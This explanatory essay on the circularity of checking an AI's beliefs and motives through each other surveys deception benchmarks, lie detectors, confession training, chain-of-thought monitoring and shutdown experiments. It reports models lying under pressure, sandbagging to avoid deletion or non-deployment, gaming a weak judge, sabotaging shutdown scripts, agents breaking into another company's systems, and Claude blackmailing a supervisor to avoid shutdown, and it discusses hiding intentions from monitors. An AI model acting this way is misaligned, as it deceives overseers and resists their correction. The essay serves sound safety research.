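# The circularity of checking an AI's beliefs and its motives each through the other

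## What is the circle between checking an AI's beliefs and checking its motives?

Researchers who assess the safety of an AI system want to know its beliefs and its motives. They can ask it what it believes, but its answer is good evidence only if it has a motive to answer honestly, so they also need to know its motives. They can infer those from its actions, but only if they know what it believed when it acted, so each check depends on the other.

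The problem comes up mainly with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which answer questions about themselves and the world in ordinary sentences. Philosophers discussed a version of it long before these models existed, when they asked how anyone could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch.

### Belief, motive, report and deception

Here, a belief is something a system takes to be true, with some degree of confidence, insofar as it guides what the system does. A motive is what the system is disposed to bring about. Philosophers usually call this a "desire" and AI researchers a "goal", but the choice of word does not affect this problem. The distinction between belief and motive matters a great deal. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system that believes a war has broken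 out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal, although both states are about a war.

None of this requires that AI systems be conscious. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, in a thin sense of "represents" and "aims". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a more demanding standard, though still one about behaviour, which comes from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On their definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Beliefs and desires are therefore attributed together, because the pair predicts the actions, and this creates most of the difficulty in checking either through the other.

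A belief report is a system's statement of what it believes, including statements in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true, from truthfulness, which is saying what is true. The circle concerns whether a report is honest, and an honest report can still be wrong.

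*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. This excludes much of what people loosely call deception, such as a stick insect fooling predators without planning to. A poker player's bluff does qualify, because she bets high based on what she expects her opponent to conclude. Calling an AI strategically deceptive is therefore a claim about both its beliefs and its motives, and an evaluator who has established only one of them has not established deception.

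### The argument

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A report shows what an AI believes only given that the AI has a motive to report honestly.
2. Behaviour shows what an AI's motives are only given what the AI believes.
3. So neither check can come first.

The first premise rules out a method that works well in ordinary cases. Asking a model about a claim several times in different words is often enough to find out whether it believes the claim, as Smith and colleagues grant. The method fails when the model is sustaining a lie, because a competent liar also gives consistent answers.

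The second premise rests on what Chalmers describes as the belief-desire-action principle: roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in a way that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Applying this principle requires knowing the system's beliefs. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a log file. It was tidying up if it believed the file was a spare copy, but destroying evidence if it believed the file was the only record of its own mistakes. The deletion is the same either way, so someone who does not know what the assistant believed about the file cannot tell which it was doing.

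However, the phrase "only given" is ambiguous. It could mean that a report is no evidence unless the evaluator already knows the motive, or that the report's weight as evidence depends on how likely an honest motive is. The first reading leads to a much more sweeping conclusion than the second, and most of the disagreement about how bad the circle is comes from this ambiguity.

### The missing legs of the triad

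Smith and colleagues restate this relation in a more usable form, which they call the intentional triad. A rational agent has desires and beliefs and takes actions, and an observer who knows any two of these can often predict the third. For example, if a dog wants food and believes that nobody is guarding the plate, the observer expects it to eat the food.

People can also infer beliefs from actions and desires, which is how they study animals. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's motive in most situations, and once biologists roughly know the motive, they can use the animal's behaviour as evidence of what it believes. Smith and colleagues add that a lot of uncertainty still remains about exactly how to describe an animal's beliefs.

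They argue that two parts of the triad are missing for language models. Nobody has a comparable list of drives for these models, and researchers still dispute whether they have drives at all. Their beliefs are also uncertain, because they shift with context far more than an animal's do. A few lines of instructions can change what a model believes about its situation or merely get it to play a part, and the two look much alike from outside.

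The remaining element, action, is also weak evidence, because in a plain conversation a model does almost nothing but talk. The most convincing evidence that a person is lying is an action that contradicts their story. A model that only talks can at most contradict one statement with another, which leaves open which of the two it believed. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that take actions, such as software agents, may be better subjects for this reason.

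### A worked example

Suppose an AI reviews a piece of code and says it is safe, but the user cannot confirm this by reading the code. Friedl and colleagues use code-checking as an example because code can contain failures too subtle for a human engineer to detect.

Suppose the AI is either honest and says what it believes, or deceptive and says "safe" whatever it believes. Suppose also that it believes either that the code is safe or that it is flawed. The user considers these four cases equally likely before the AI says anything.

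| Motive | Belief about the code | Probability before | Would the AI say "safe"? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Safe | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Honest | Flawed | 1/4 | No | 0 |
| Deceptive | Safe | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Deceptive | Flawed | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |

The statement rules out only the case of an honest AI that believes the code is flawed. It was equally likely in each of the other three cases, so each now has a probability of one third.

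Adding up the rows shows that the probability that the AI is honest has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, because a deceptive AI was certain to say "safe" and an honest one had only an even chance of saying it. The probability that the AI believes the code is safe has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, so the user has learned something about the AI's belief while trusting the AI less.

A general formula shows where the first premise enters. Let *h* be the initial probability that the AI is honest and *b* the initial probability that it believes the code safe, and let the two be independent. The AI says "safe" unless it is honest and believes the code flawed, so the probability of hearing "safe" is 1 − *h*(1 − *b*). After hearing it, the probability that the AI believes the code safe is

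*b* / (1 − *h*(1 − *b*)).

If *h* is 0, this equals *b*, and the report was no help. If *h* is 1, this equals 1, and the report settled the question. If *b* is 1/2 and *h* is 0.9, this is about 0.91. The report's value as evidence depends on the motive, as the premise says, but only by degrees.

Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't change the probabilities, because the AI gives the same answer in all three remaining cases. The 2/3 is also about what the AI believes, and an honest AI can be mistaken about code. The example also assumes a deceiver that never says "flawed", so an AI that said it would prove itself honest. A more patient deceiver might report a few real flaws first to earn trust.

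### Circle, regress or underdetermination

Three different complaints tend to get mixed together at this point, and they do not have the same consequences.

The first is circularity proper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an epistemically circular argument as one that defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises from that same source. A direct example would be asking an AI whether it is honest and believing the answer. The circle between beliefs and motives is a little longer. The evaluator trusts the AI's reports because of a view about its motives, and bases that view on what only those reports revealed about its beliefs.

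This sort of circularity is not always a reason to distrust a source. The philosopher William Alston argued that people cannot show perception or memory to be reliable in any other way, and few conclude that they should stop trusting them. But it would be odd to extend that trust to a language model, because its reports are not a basic source of knowledge for anyone. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* argues, with some qualifications, that asking a questionable source about its own reliability is no worse than asking it about anything else, because the mistake is relying on a questionable source at all. On that view, asking the AI "are you honest?" is a mistake for the same reason as asking it "is this code safe?", and the circularity adds no further problem.

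This circle differs from a regress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* sorts chains of reasons into those that stop, those that repeat and those that continue forever without repeating. If a second AI vouches for the first, a third has to vouch for the second, and so on. That is a regress, and it ends with a checker that needs no checking. The chain from reports to motives and back to beliefs repeats instead. Someone breaks the circle by learning something about the belief or the motive without relying on the other.

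The third complaint, underdetermination, is a claim about evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An observer who knows only the total can rule out six oranges, but cannot tell whether the person bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. An AI's behaviour likewise rules out some combinations of belief and motive but leaves several possible, as the three surviving rows of the table show.

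Smith and colleagues tested a case with this structure on Google's model Gemini. They told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Someone who assumes that Gemini still believed it was Gemini will count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the instructions changed the belief, which would make the statement honest, though false. They thought it less likely that Gemini was only obeying orders, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. That argument is suggestive at best, but it is the right kind because it uses a new observation that the two explanations predict differently.

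Such observations may not always exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes choices that present evidence leaves open from choices that all possible evidence would leave open. Some cases of the second kind may be harmless. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a man who left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, and this hardly matters. But an AI that calls the code safe while believing it is flawed is not harmless. Friedl and colleagues prove that training feedback based only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

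The argument is strongest as a claim of underdetermination. If the circle were strict, a report would provide no evidence until the motive was known, but in the worked example the report raised the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Partial knowledge of either the beliefs or the motives also narrows the possibilities for the other. In the shopping example, an observer who learns that the shopper bought at most two oranges knows that the shopper bought at least six apples, though not exactly how many.

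Smolin and Wilder offer some evidence that the narrowing can be large in practice. They asked nine language models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of roughly 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from the full set of answers. So a report can be a very good guide to what a model will do. But the tasks gave the models no particular reason to mislead anyone. Even in Werewolf, which is built on lying, the model judged from the position of a player who was not the werewolf. The result therefore shows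 how well a report predicts a model's behavior when *h* is high, but low values of *h* were not tested.

### Four proposed ways out

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, might let researchers read a model's beliefs without asking for them, although *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* warns that nobody yet knows how to get from a description of a model's algorithms to its beliefs and desires. Evaluators can also use independent ground truth by asking questions whose answers they already know. *Did you lie?* (2026) does this, and counts a correct answer to a neutrally worded question as evidence that the model believes it. A weaker, trusted model could check the stronger one if people have good grounds to think the weaker model is incapable of strategic deception. Joint verification tests beliefs and motives as pairs, without trying to establish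 either first. The philosopher David Lewis proposed something similar in a 1974 paper that Chalmers takes as a model, which starts from all the physical facts about a person and solves for beliefs, desires and meanings together.

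## Why does trusting a belief report require knowing the motive?

One way to catch a liar is to ask the same question twice, once when the person has no reason to lie and once when they do. If the answers differ, the second was probably a lie. Many tests of honesty in language models work like this. Nobody has to know the model's motives beforehand, but the tests are still circular because they assume that the model was honest the first time, which is an assumption about its motive. They also assume that the model still believed the same thing the second time.

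### Asking twice

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into a standard test of about 1,500 cases. Each case pairs a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a human-written prompt that gives the model a reason to give a wrong answer. One prompt makes the model a publicist for a family that the truth would embarrass.

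The model answers under this pressure. Separately, it answers the same question three times in neutral wording. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions that check whether its other answers are consistent. Another language model identifies the answer each reply commits the model to, and a program compares these answers. If the neutral answers agree and the pressured answer contradicts them, Ren and colleagues count the pressured answer as a lie. They don't count evasive answers. They also don't count cases where the neutral answers disagree, because then the model has no settled belief to contradict.

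This method separates lying from being wrong, because a model that is sincerely mistaken about the poverty rate gives the same wrong answer both times and does not count as lying. Among the 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested in early 2025, larger ones knew more but were no more honest. In the ten results they list, the share of lies ranged from about 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Newer models have replaced all of these, but researchers still use the method.

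The trouble is that quite different situations produce the same pair of answers.

| What is really going on | Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes X and lies under pressure | X | Not X | Lie |
| The prompt changes the model's belief from X to not X, and it honestly says so | X | Not X | Lie |
| The model believes X and is honest both times | X | X | Honest |
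| The model believes not X and lies both times | X | X | Honest |

The code reviewer in the worked example believes the code is flawed. If it says "safe" both when asked neutrally and under pressure, the test classifies it as honest but mistaken. A neutral question removes the pressure created by the prompt, but not a motive that the model has in every conversation. This hardly matters for the poverty rate, which a model has no obvious reason of its own to hide, but it matters a lot for questions about the model's own abilities or plans.

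Ren and colleagues checked their verdicts by going back to GPT-4o after it had answered under pressure, trying to take it out of its role, and asking whether its answer had been truthful. Its replies matched their verdicts in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or clearly a lie. This is decent evidence that the contradictions are not just noise. However, these replies were also given without pressure, so trusting them depends on the same assumption as trusting the first report.

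The same problem affects their attempt to explain why some models lie more than others. They measured how much each model values honesty by asking for its preferences among outcomes such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report, and found that models that valued honesty more lied less. But stated preferences are also reports, so they are a reliable measure of a model's motive only if that motive is good.

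*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one type of case in the benchmark where the prompt tells the model a fact privately and then encourages it to tell the user something else. These cases include no neutral question, and the test relies on the assumption that the model believes what the prompt told it.

The verdicts can also miss lies about anything other than the chosen proposition. Smith and colleagues describe a model playing an assistant at a church with a rodent problem. Asked whether the staff knew about the rodents, the model admitted that they did, but invented the reassuring details that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control firm was dealing with them. The benchmark marked the answer as honest because the proposition covered only whether the staff knew.

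### When the prompt changes the belief

Ren and colleagues recognized that a prompt might change what the model believes, so they excluded prompts that might reasonably persuade it, such as those claiming "new evidence suggests X". This rules out prompts that argue for a conclusion, but a prompt can also change a belief without arguing for one.

In one experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, using short, ordinary instructions like those that tell an assistant its name and which company trained it. Under a typical MASK prompt, saying "You can stop roleplaying now" and asking Gemini to describe itself almost always brought it back to its real identity. Under the Qwen instructions, this took long questioning and strong evidence, or contrived prompts like the ones people use to break a model's safety rules.

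Some variations help narrow down the explanation. The stubborn effect did not appear with characters who were obviously fictional or with political figures. The researchers also could not easily talk Gemini into identifying as Qwen when it had no standing instructions, so Gemini wasn't just agreeing with whichever identity someone had mentioned last.

When the instructions were to *pretend* to be Qwen, the sentence about roleplaying worked again, but this is weaker support for a changed belief than it looks. An instruction to pretend makes the pretence explicit, so a user can call it off. "You are Qwen" contains no mention of pretence, so a model that knew it was Gemini and was merely obeying might also keep answering as Qwen. A changed belief and simple obedience would therefore both predict much of what happened.

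Gemini says it is Gemini when asked without instructions, and says it is Qwen when asked with them. A test that compares the two answers would record a lie. But to know whether the second answer was a lie, the researchers would need to know whether Gemini was trying to tell the truth, which is what they were running the test to find out.

### Training a model to detect lies

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used the same method on a much larger scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Working in research programmes connected with the AI company Anthropic, they wanted to train models to answer the question "did you lie?" correctly. This required many correctly labelled lies, and the labelling was very hard.

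They set up 12 settings that tempt models to lie and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. Some of the settings came from MASK. In another, a chess-playing model was told it would be deleted if its rating rose too high, and it then chose a bad move and defended it. Other settings tested sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, and "self-sycophancy", in which it judges a statement differently when the statement appears to be its own. In another setting, models learned from examples that a star marks the right answer, and then saw a question with the star on a wrong one. The models chose the starred answer and justified it with arguments about the subject matter, without mentioning the star.

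Hopkins and colleagues first labeled lies by comparing each answer given under pressure with the neutral one. They then had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information about the correct answer and the setting. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, so the original self-sycophancy labels were unreliable. One reason is that a model that is unsure of an answer sometimes changes it at random. If the new answer happens to match the user's view, a rule that only compares answers will count it as sycophancy.

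The revised labels may also be wrong, and Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it difficult to trust even their best ones. They compared GPT-5 with a human annotator on ten or fewer examples of each kind, and the two agreed on all the sycophancy examples but on only 60% of those from games. They also instructed GPT-5 to judge by content and not to infer intent. So a "lie" in this dataset is a statement that conflicts with the evidence about what the model knew, whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone.

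The researchers then trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family on half the types of lie and tested them on the rest. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before training | 0.60 |
| After training, on types of lie it had trained on | 0.95 |
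| After training, on new types of lie | 0.70 to 0.75 |

On new types of lie, the trained detectors did barely better than simply asking an untrained model. More varied training data did not help. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability did fairly well on another kind, the chess setting, but one trained on factual lies did not detect lies told in a role. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that their detectors had learned the features of each setting rather than those of lying itself.

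Asking larger models worked much better. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training, compared with 0.46 to 0.80 for the largest Gemma model, depending on the type of lie and the wording. All the models did better when asked whether "the assistant" in a transcript was lying than when asked "did you lie?".

The result for Qwen shows that a large model can recognise a lie that is visible in the transcript. It doesn't show that a large model will admit to a lie that only it could know about, so the circle may be a problem for large models as well as small ones. The labels came from a model that read the transcript with some extra information, and another capable model can find many of the same contradictions by reading the transcript, without any knowledge of its own beliefs. The advantage of the third-person question also suggests that Qwen could have answered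 this way, as does the fact that some settings openly instructed the model to lie.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons why training failed, any of which would mean that some labels were wrong. First, the model may have no access to what caused its answer. In the setting with the stars, the part of the computation that writes the explanation may lack the information that the star mattered, so the model makes up a plausible reason without concealing anything. Second, some apparent lies may be reflexes, where the framing of the question determined the answer and the model had no plan to mislead. Third, the context may have changed the model's belief, as perhaps happened with Gemini.

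A good motive isn't enough to make a model's report trustworthy, because even a perfectly honest model may lack access to its own reasons and so misreport its thinking.

These results don't rule out a trained lie detector, since the experiments used a light form of training on fairly small models in artificial settings. But a better detector would still need correct labels to learn from, and producing them requires judging what the model believed and intended.

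### Paying for honest answers

If trusting a report depends on the motive behind it, perhaps the evaluator can supply the motive by rewarding honest reports. Statisticians and economists have long done this for human forecasters with payment formulas called proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, an expert who cares only about the payment does best by reporting exactly what she believes.

The quadratic score is the standard example. Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability *p* and reports the probability *r*. Its score is 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. The score it expects is therefore

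*p*(1 − (1 − *r*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²),

which simplifies to

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The agent controls only *r*, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when *r* = *p* and lowers the expected score whenever the two differ. An agent that believes the probability is 0.3 but reports 0.7 lowers its expected score by (0.4)² = 0.16, so it should report 0.3.

Now suppose the agent also gains something from reporting a high probability, whatever happens later. Perhaps the event is "this code will run without a security failure", and the agent wants people to use the code. Let the gain be *b* for each unit of reported probability (this is not the *b* of the code-review example). The agent now maximises

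1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)² + *br*.

The slope of this with respect to *r* is −2(*r* − *p*) + *b*, which is zero when

*r* = *p* + *b*/2,

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. If the agent believes 0.3 and *b* is 0.8, its best report is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. It still gives up 0.16 of its score, but it gains 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 from the higher report.

An honest agent that believes 0.7 and has no side benefit reports 0.7. So does an agent that believes 0.5 and has a side benefit *b* of 0.4, and one that believes 0.9 but would rather people did not use the code, with a *b* of −0.4. We can learn only the sum *p* + *b*/2 from the report, where *p* is the belief. Unless we know *b*, the belief is unidentifiable, which means that different values of it fit the data equally well.

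Rough knowledge of *b* still helps. If the evaluator knows that *b* is between 0 and 0.2, a report of 0.7 means a belief between 0.6 and 0.7. The evaluator can also scale up the score. Multiplying it by 10 changes the best report to *p* + *b*/20, so the agent that believes 0.3 now reports 0.34. This works whenever the evaluator can put an upper bound on what the agent stands to gain. It fails if the agent may care enormously about the outcome, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

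Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in people. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he wants the mayor to expect rain. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty the expert's best policy only if it subtracts whatever he gains from the decision his forecast leads to. The mayor therefore has to know the forecaster's interests. Keeping her decision rule secret would reduce his incentive to mislead her but would not remove it.

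Boutilier also shows that the mayor can keep the forecaster approximately honest if she knows his interests approximately. If she knows each of his possible gains to within an amount δ, and bases her payments on estimates within that range, he can never gain more than 2δ by misreporting. A rule that punishes misreports steeply enough also keeps his forecast close to his belief. But the mayor still has to estimate his interests somehow. Boutilier mentions in a footnote that the mayor could infer limits on his interests from his observed behaviour, but to do that she would need to know what he believed when he acted.

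An interest in the event can distort a report too, even if nobody acts on the forecast. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) show that this can happen when an expert does not value every extra dollar equally. Suppose a homeowner is asked how likely a flood is. Money will be worth more to her if her house floods, so she benefits from overstating the risk to get a larger payment in that case. An expert with no stake in the event may also misreport under a scoring rule if she values money this way, although the effect vanishes as the payments become very small. But outweighing a side benefit from misreporting requires large payments.

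There are two further difficulties with AI systems. First, someone must eventually find out whether the event happened, which may take years for a subtle flaw in code. Second, the score can motivate only an agent that wants a high score. Training uses reward to adjust the system, not to motivate one whose wants are already known, and what the system ends up wanting as a result is what is in doubt.

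### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to remove one source of side benefits from training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a separate output, called a confession, that the model gives when prompted after its answer to the user. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything that was uncertain.

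During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If a model cheats on a coding test and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself and still keep the proceeds.

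In the scoring rule's terms, a model in ordinary training gets a side benefit from reporting "I followed the instructions", because admitting otherwise would reduce its reward. Developers can remove that benefit by separating the two rewards, without knowing anything about the model's other motives. But this removes only the benefit that their reward scheme created. A model that wants to avoid retraining, for example, would still have a reason to hide what it did.

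OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. The average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is the probability of both events, so the share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, for example, that share would be 8.8%.

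A more surprising result came from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the model's answers and its confessions. The tasks asked for sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, which fooled the judge. Although the same judge graded the confessions, they became more accurate as training went on, and by the end they covered nearly every failure.

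Barak and colleagues use the effort involved to explain why a model might cheat on a task but confess honestly afterwards. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. The model can expect more reward from the trick. Afterwards, it can easily show how the trick worked. If a false confession would get past the judge half the time and a true one more often, the model can expect more reward from confessing truthfully.

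This argument depends on the judge being able to recognise a true confession. It can when the evidence is in the transcript, as with a miscounted sentence. Evidence about what the model believed or wanted is harder to produce, and one follow-up result fits this worry. On a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, confessions seemed to get worse with training. When Barak and colleagues looked at the cases, the model had usually admitted that it gave wrong answers, but it had not admitted its motive, which was to stay below the score at which, according to the test, nobody would deploy it.

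OpenAI reports that most failed confessions came from confusion, not from an attempt to mislead. That may well be true, but someone had to judge the model's beliefs and motives from its behaviour to reach that conclusion. Friedl and colleagues' result, that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, also applies here. OpenAI presents the method as a small-scale proof of concept for revealing misbehaviour, and the evidence for that more modest claim is encouraging.

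### Written reasoning as a report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought is also a source of belief reports. It deserves more trust than an answer to a question, for a good reason. Barak and colleagues point out that a confession is under pressure to be honest, whereas a chain of thought is under pressure only to be useful for the task. If the model needs the text to work out a complicated plan, filling it with false statements would spoil the plan. The text is then credible because the model depends on it, whether or not the model has a motive to be honest with a reader.

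When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, Smith and colleagues agree that labelling the result as deception is generally unambiguous. Transcripts without such a statement are harder to label. If researchers label them all as honest, they will mislabel any deception that the model planned without writing it down. A detector tested on those labels might catch only the deception that a reader could already see in the transcript.

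How much we can rely on the text therefore depends on whether models still need to write it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for monitoring it successfully. The model must write out its reasoning and need to do so for complex problems. The text must be readable and faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the model performed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

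The condition that models need the text became less likely to hold in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in September that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning, and that the model could do far more tasks without writing any reasoning. Davies and Bearman report similar concerns from Anthropic about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it found the text still legible and informative. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the companies rely mainly on private tests and none publishes all the measures that Davies and Bearman recommend.

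Chains of thought are still worth reading. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor either the chain of thought or the confession, the monitor often did better with the chain of thought, though the tests were not especially well suited to confessions.

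Developers can damage this evidence by trying to improve it. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions gives it a reason to leave them out, and Davies and Bearman warn that the model may learn to hide the intentions without changing its behaviour. In terms of the scoring rule, the penalty gives innocent-looking text a side benefit. Readers would then need to know how strongly the model wants to look innocent before trusting that text, just as they would with an ordinary answer.

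## Why does inferring a motive require knowing the beliefs?

An evaluator who doesn't trust an AI's reports can watch what it does instead. If a model disables a shutdown script, that remains a fact whatever the model says afterwards. But what the action shows about the model's motive depends on what the model thought was happening, and researchers have struggled to establish that in the best-known cases of AI misbehaviour from 2025 and 2026.

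### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, gave language models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

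Getting around the shutdown looks like a survival drive, which theorists had predicted because an agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running. But the user had also told the models to solve the maths problems, and a model that only wanted to do as it was told might have put that instruction first. It might even have believed that the user wanted it to get around the shutdown.

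Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tried to separate these explanations in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They began with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning they could read. In their version of the experiment, Gemini accepted the shutdown at once in only 7% of 1,000 runs. They then warned it that a shutdown notice might come and told it to comply if one did, which raised the figure to 84%. In the remaining runs, Gemini wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress.

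So they told Gemini that the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and that the way to comply was to keep requesting problems. Gemini then complied every time, even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions worked every time on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths problems.

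Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, with less success. It later tested 13 models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review of the evidence, reports the results. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, tested both groups' wording on o4-mini.

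| Experiment | Model | What the prompt said about shutdown | Runs with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, 2025 | o3 | Nothing | 79% |
| Palisade, 2025 | codex-mini | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | 47% |
| Rajamanoharan and Nanda | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 93% |
| Rajamanoharan and Nanda | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Comply if a notice comes | 16% |
| Rajamanoharan and Nanda | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | It takes precedence, and how to comply | 0% |
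| BlueDot | o4-mini | Palisade's wording | about 15% |
| BlueDot | o4-mini | Rajamanoharan and Nanda's wording, adapted | 0% |
| Palisade's later tests | Grok 4 | Allow it | 72% |
| Palisade's later tests | Grok 4 | Allow it, even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Palisade's later tests | Grok 4 | It takes priority over literally any other instruction | 2% |

The rates are not all comparable, because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance, including harmless actions like submitting the answers early. When they tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own setup, these worked less well than theirs, so the exact wording explains at least part of the disagreement.

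The two groups' views on the motive are also closer than one would expect from the numbers. In the discussion of Palisade's post, a Palisade researcher says that a survival drive was only one hypothesis, and mostly not a good explanation of what they saw.

### What compliance shows

A small calculation shows how belief and motive trade off here. Suppose a model assigns a value of 1 to doing what the user wants and a value of *s* to staying switched on. Let *q* be the probability, in the model's view, that the user wants it to get around the shutdown. Resisting is then worth *q* + *s* to the model and complying is worth 1 − *q*, so the model resists if

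*s* > 1 − 2*q*.

A model with no interest in survival (*s* = 0) resists if it thinks the user probably wants it to. A model that puts that probability, *q*, at only 0.1 resists if *s* is above 0.8. The two models have very different motives, but an observer who sees both disable the script can't tell which is which without knowing *q*.

Clear instructions push *q* towards 0, where only a model with *s* above 1 resists. Perfect compliance therefore shows that the model cares less about staying on than about doing what the user wants. But *s* could still be above 0, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation. The calculation also leaves out any wish to finish the maths problems, which would make resistance more likely.

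There is some evidence that *q* was high. Gemini wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, and in 89% of such runs when it had received a warning. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle. However, these figures cover only the runs where Gemini didn't comply. If it suspected this just as often when it complied, the suspicion would not explain the resistance.

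Palisade tried to measure the survival motive more directly by telling models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. This seems to show that *s* matters, but Palisade admits that the prompt is unrealistic and that the models probably recognised it as fiction, so it could have raised *q* as well as *s*. A commenter on the post rewrote the task as a game in which allowing the shutdown earned the points. In that version, adding a similar sentence made no appreciable difference.

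### When the model says the scenario is real

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. From these, Claude could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

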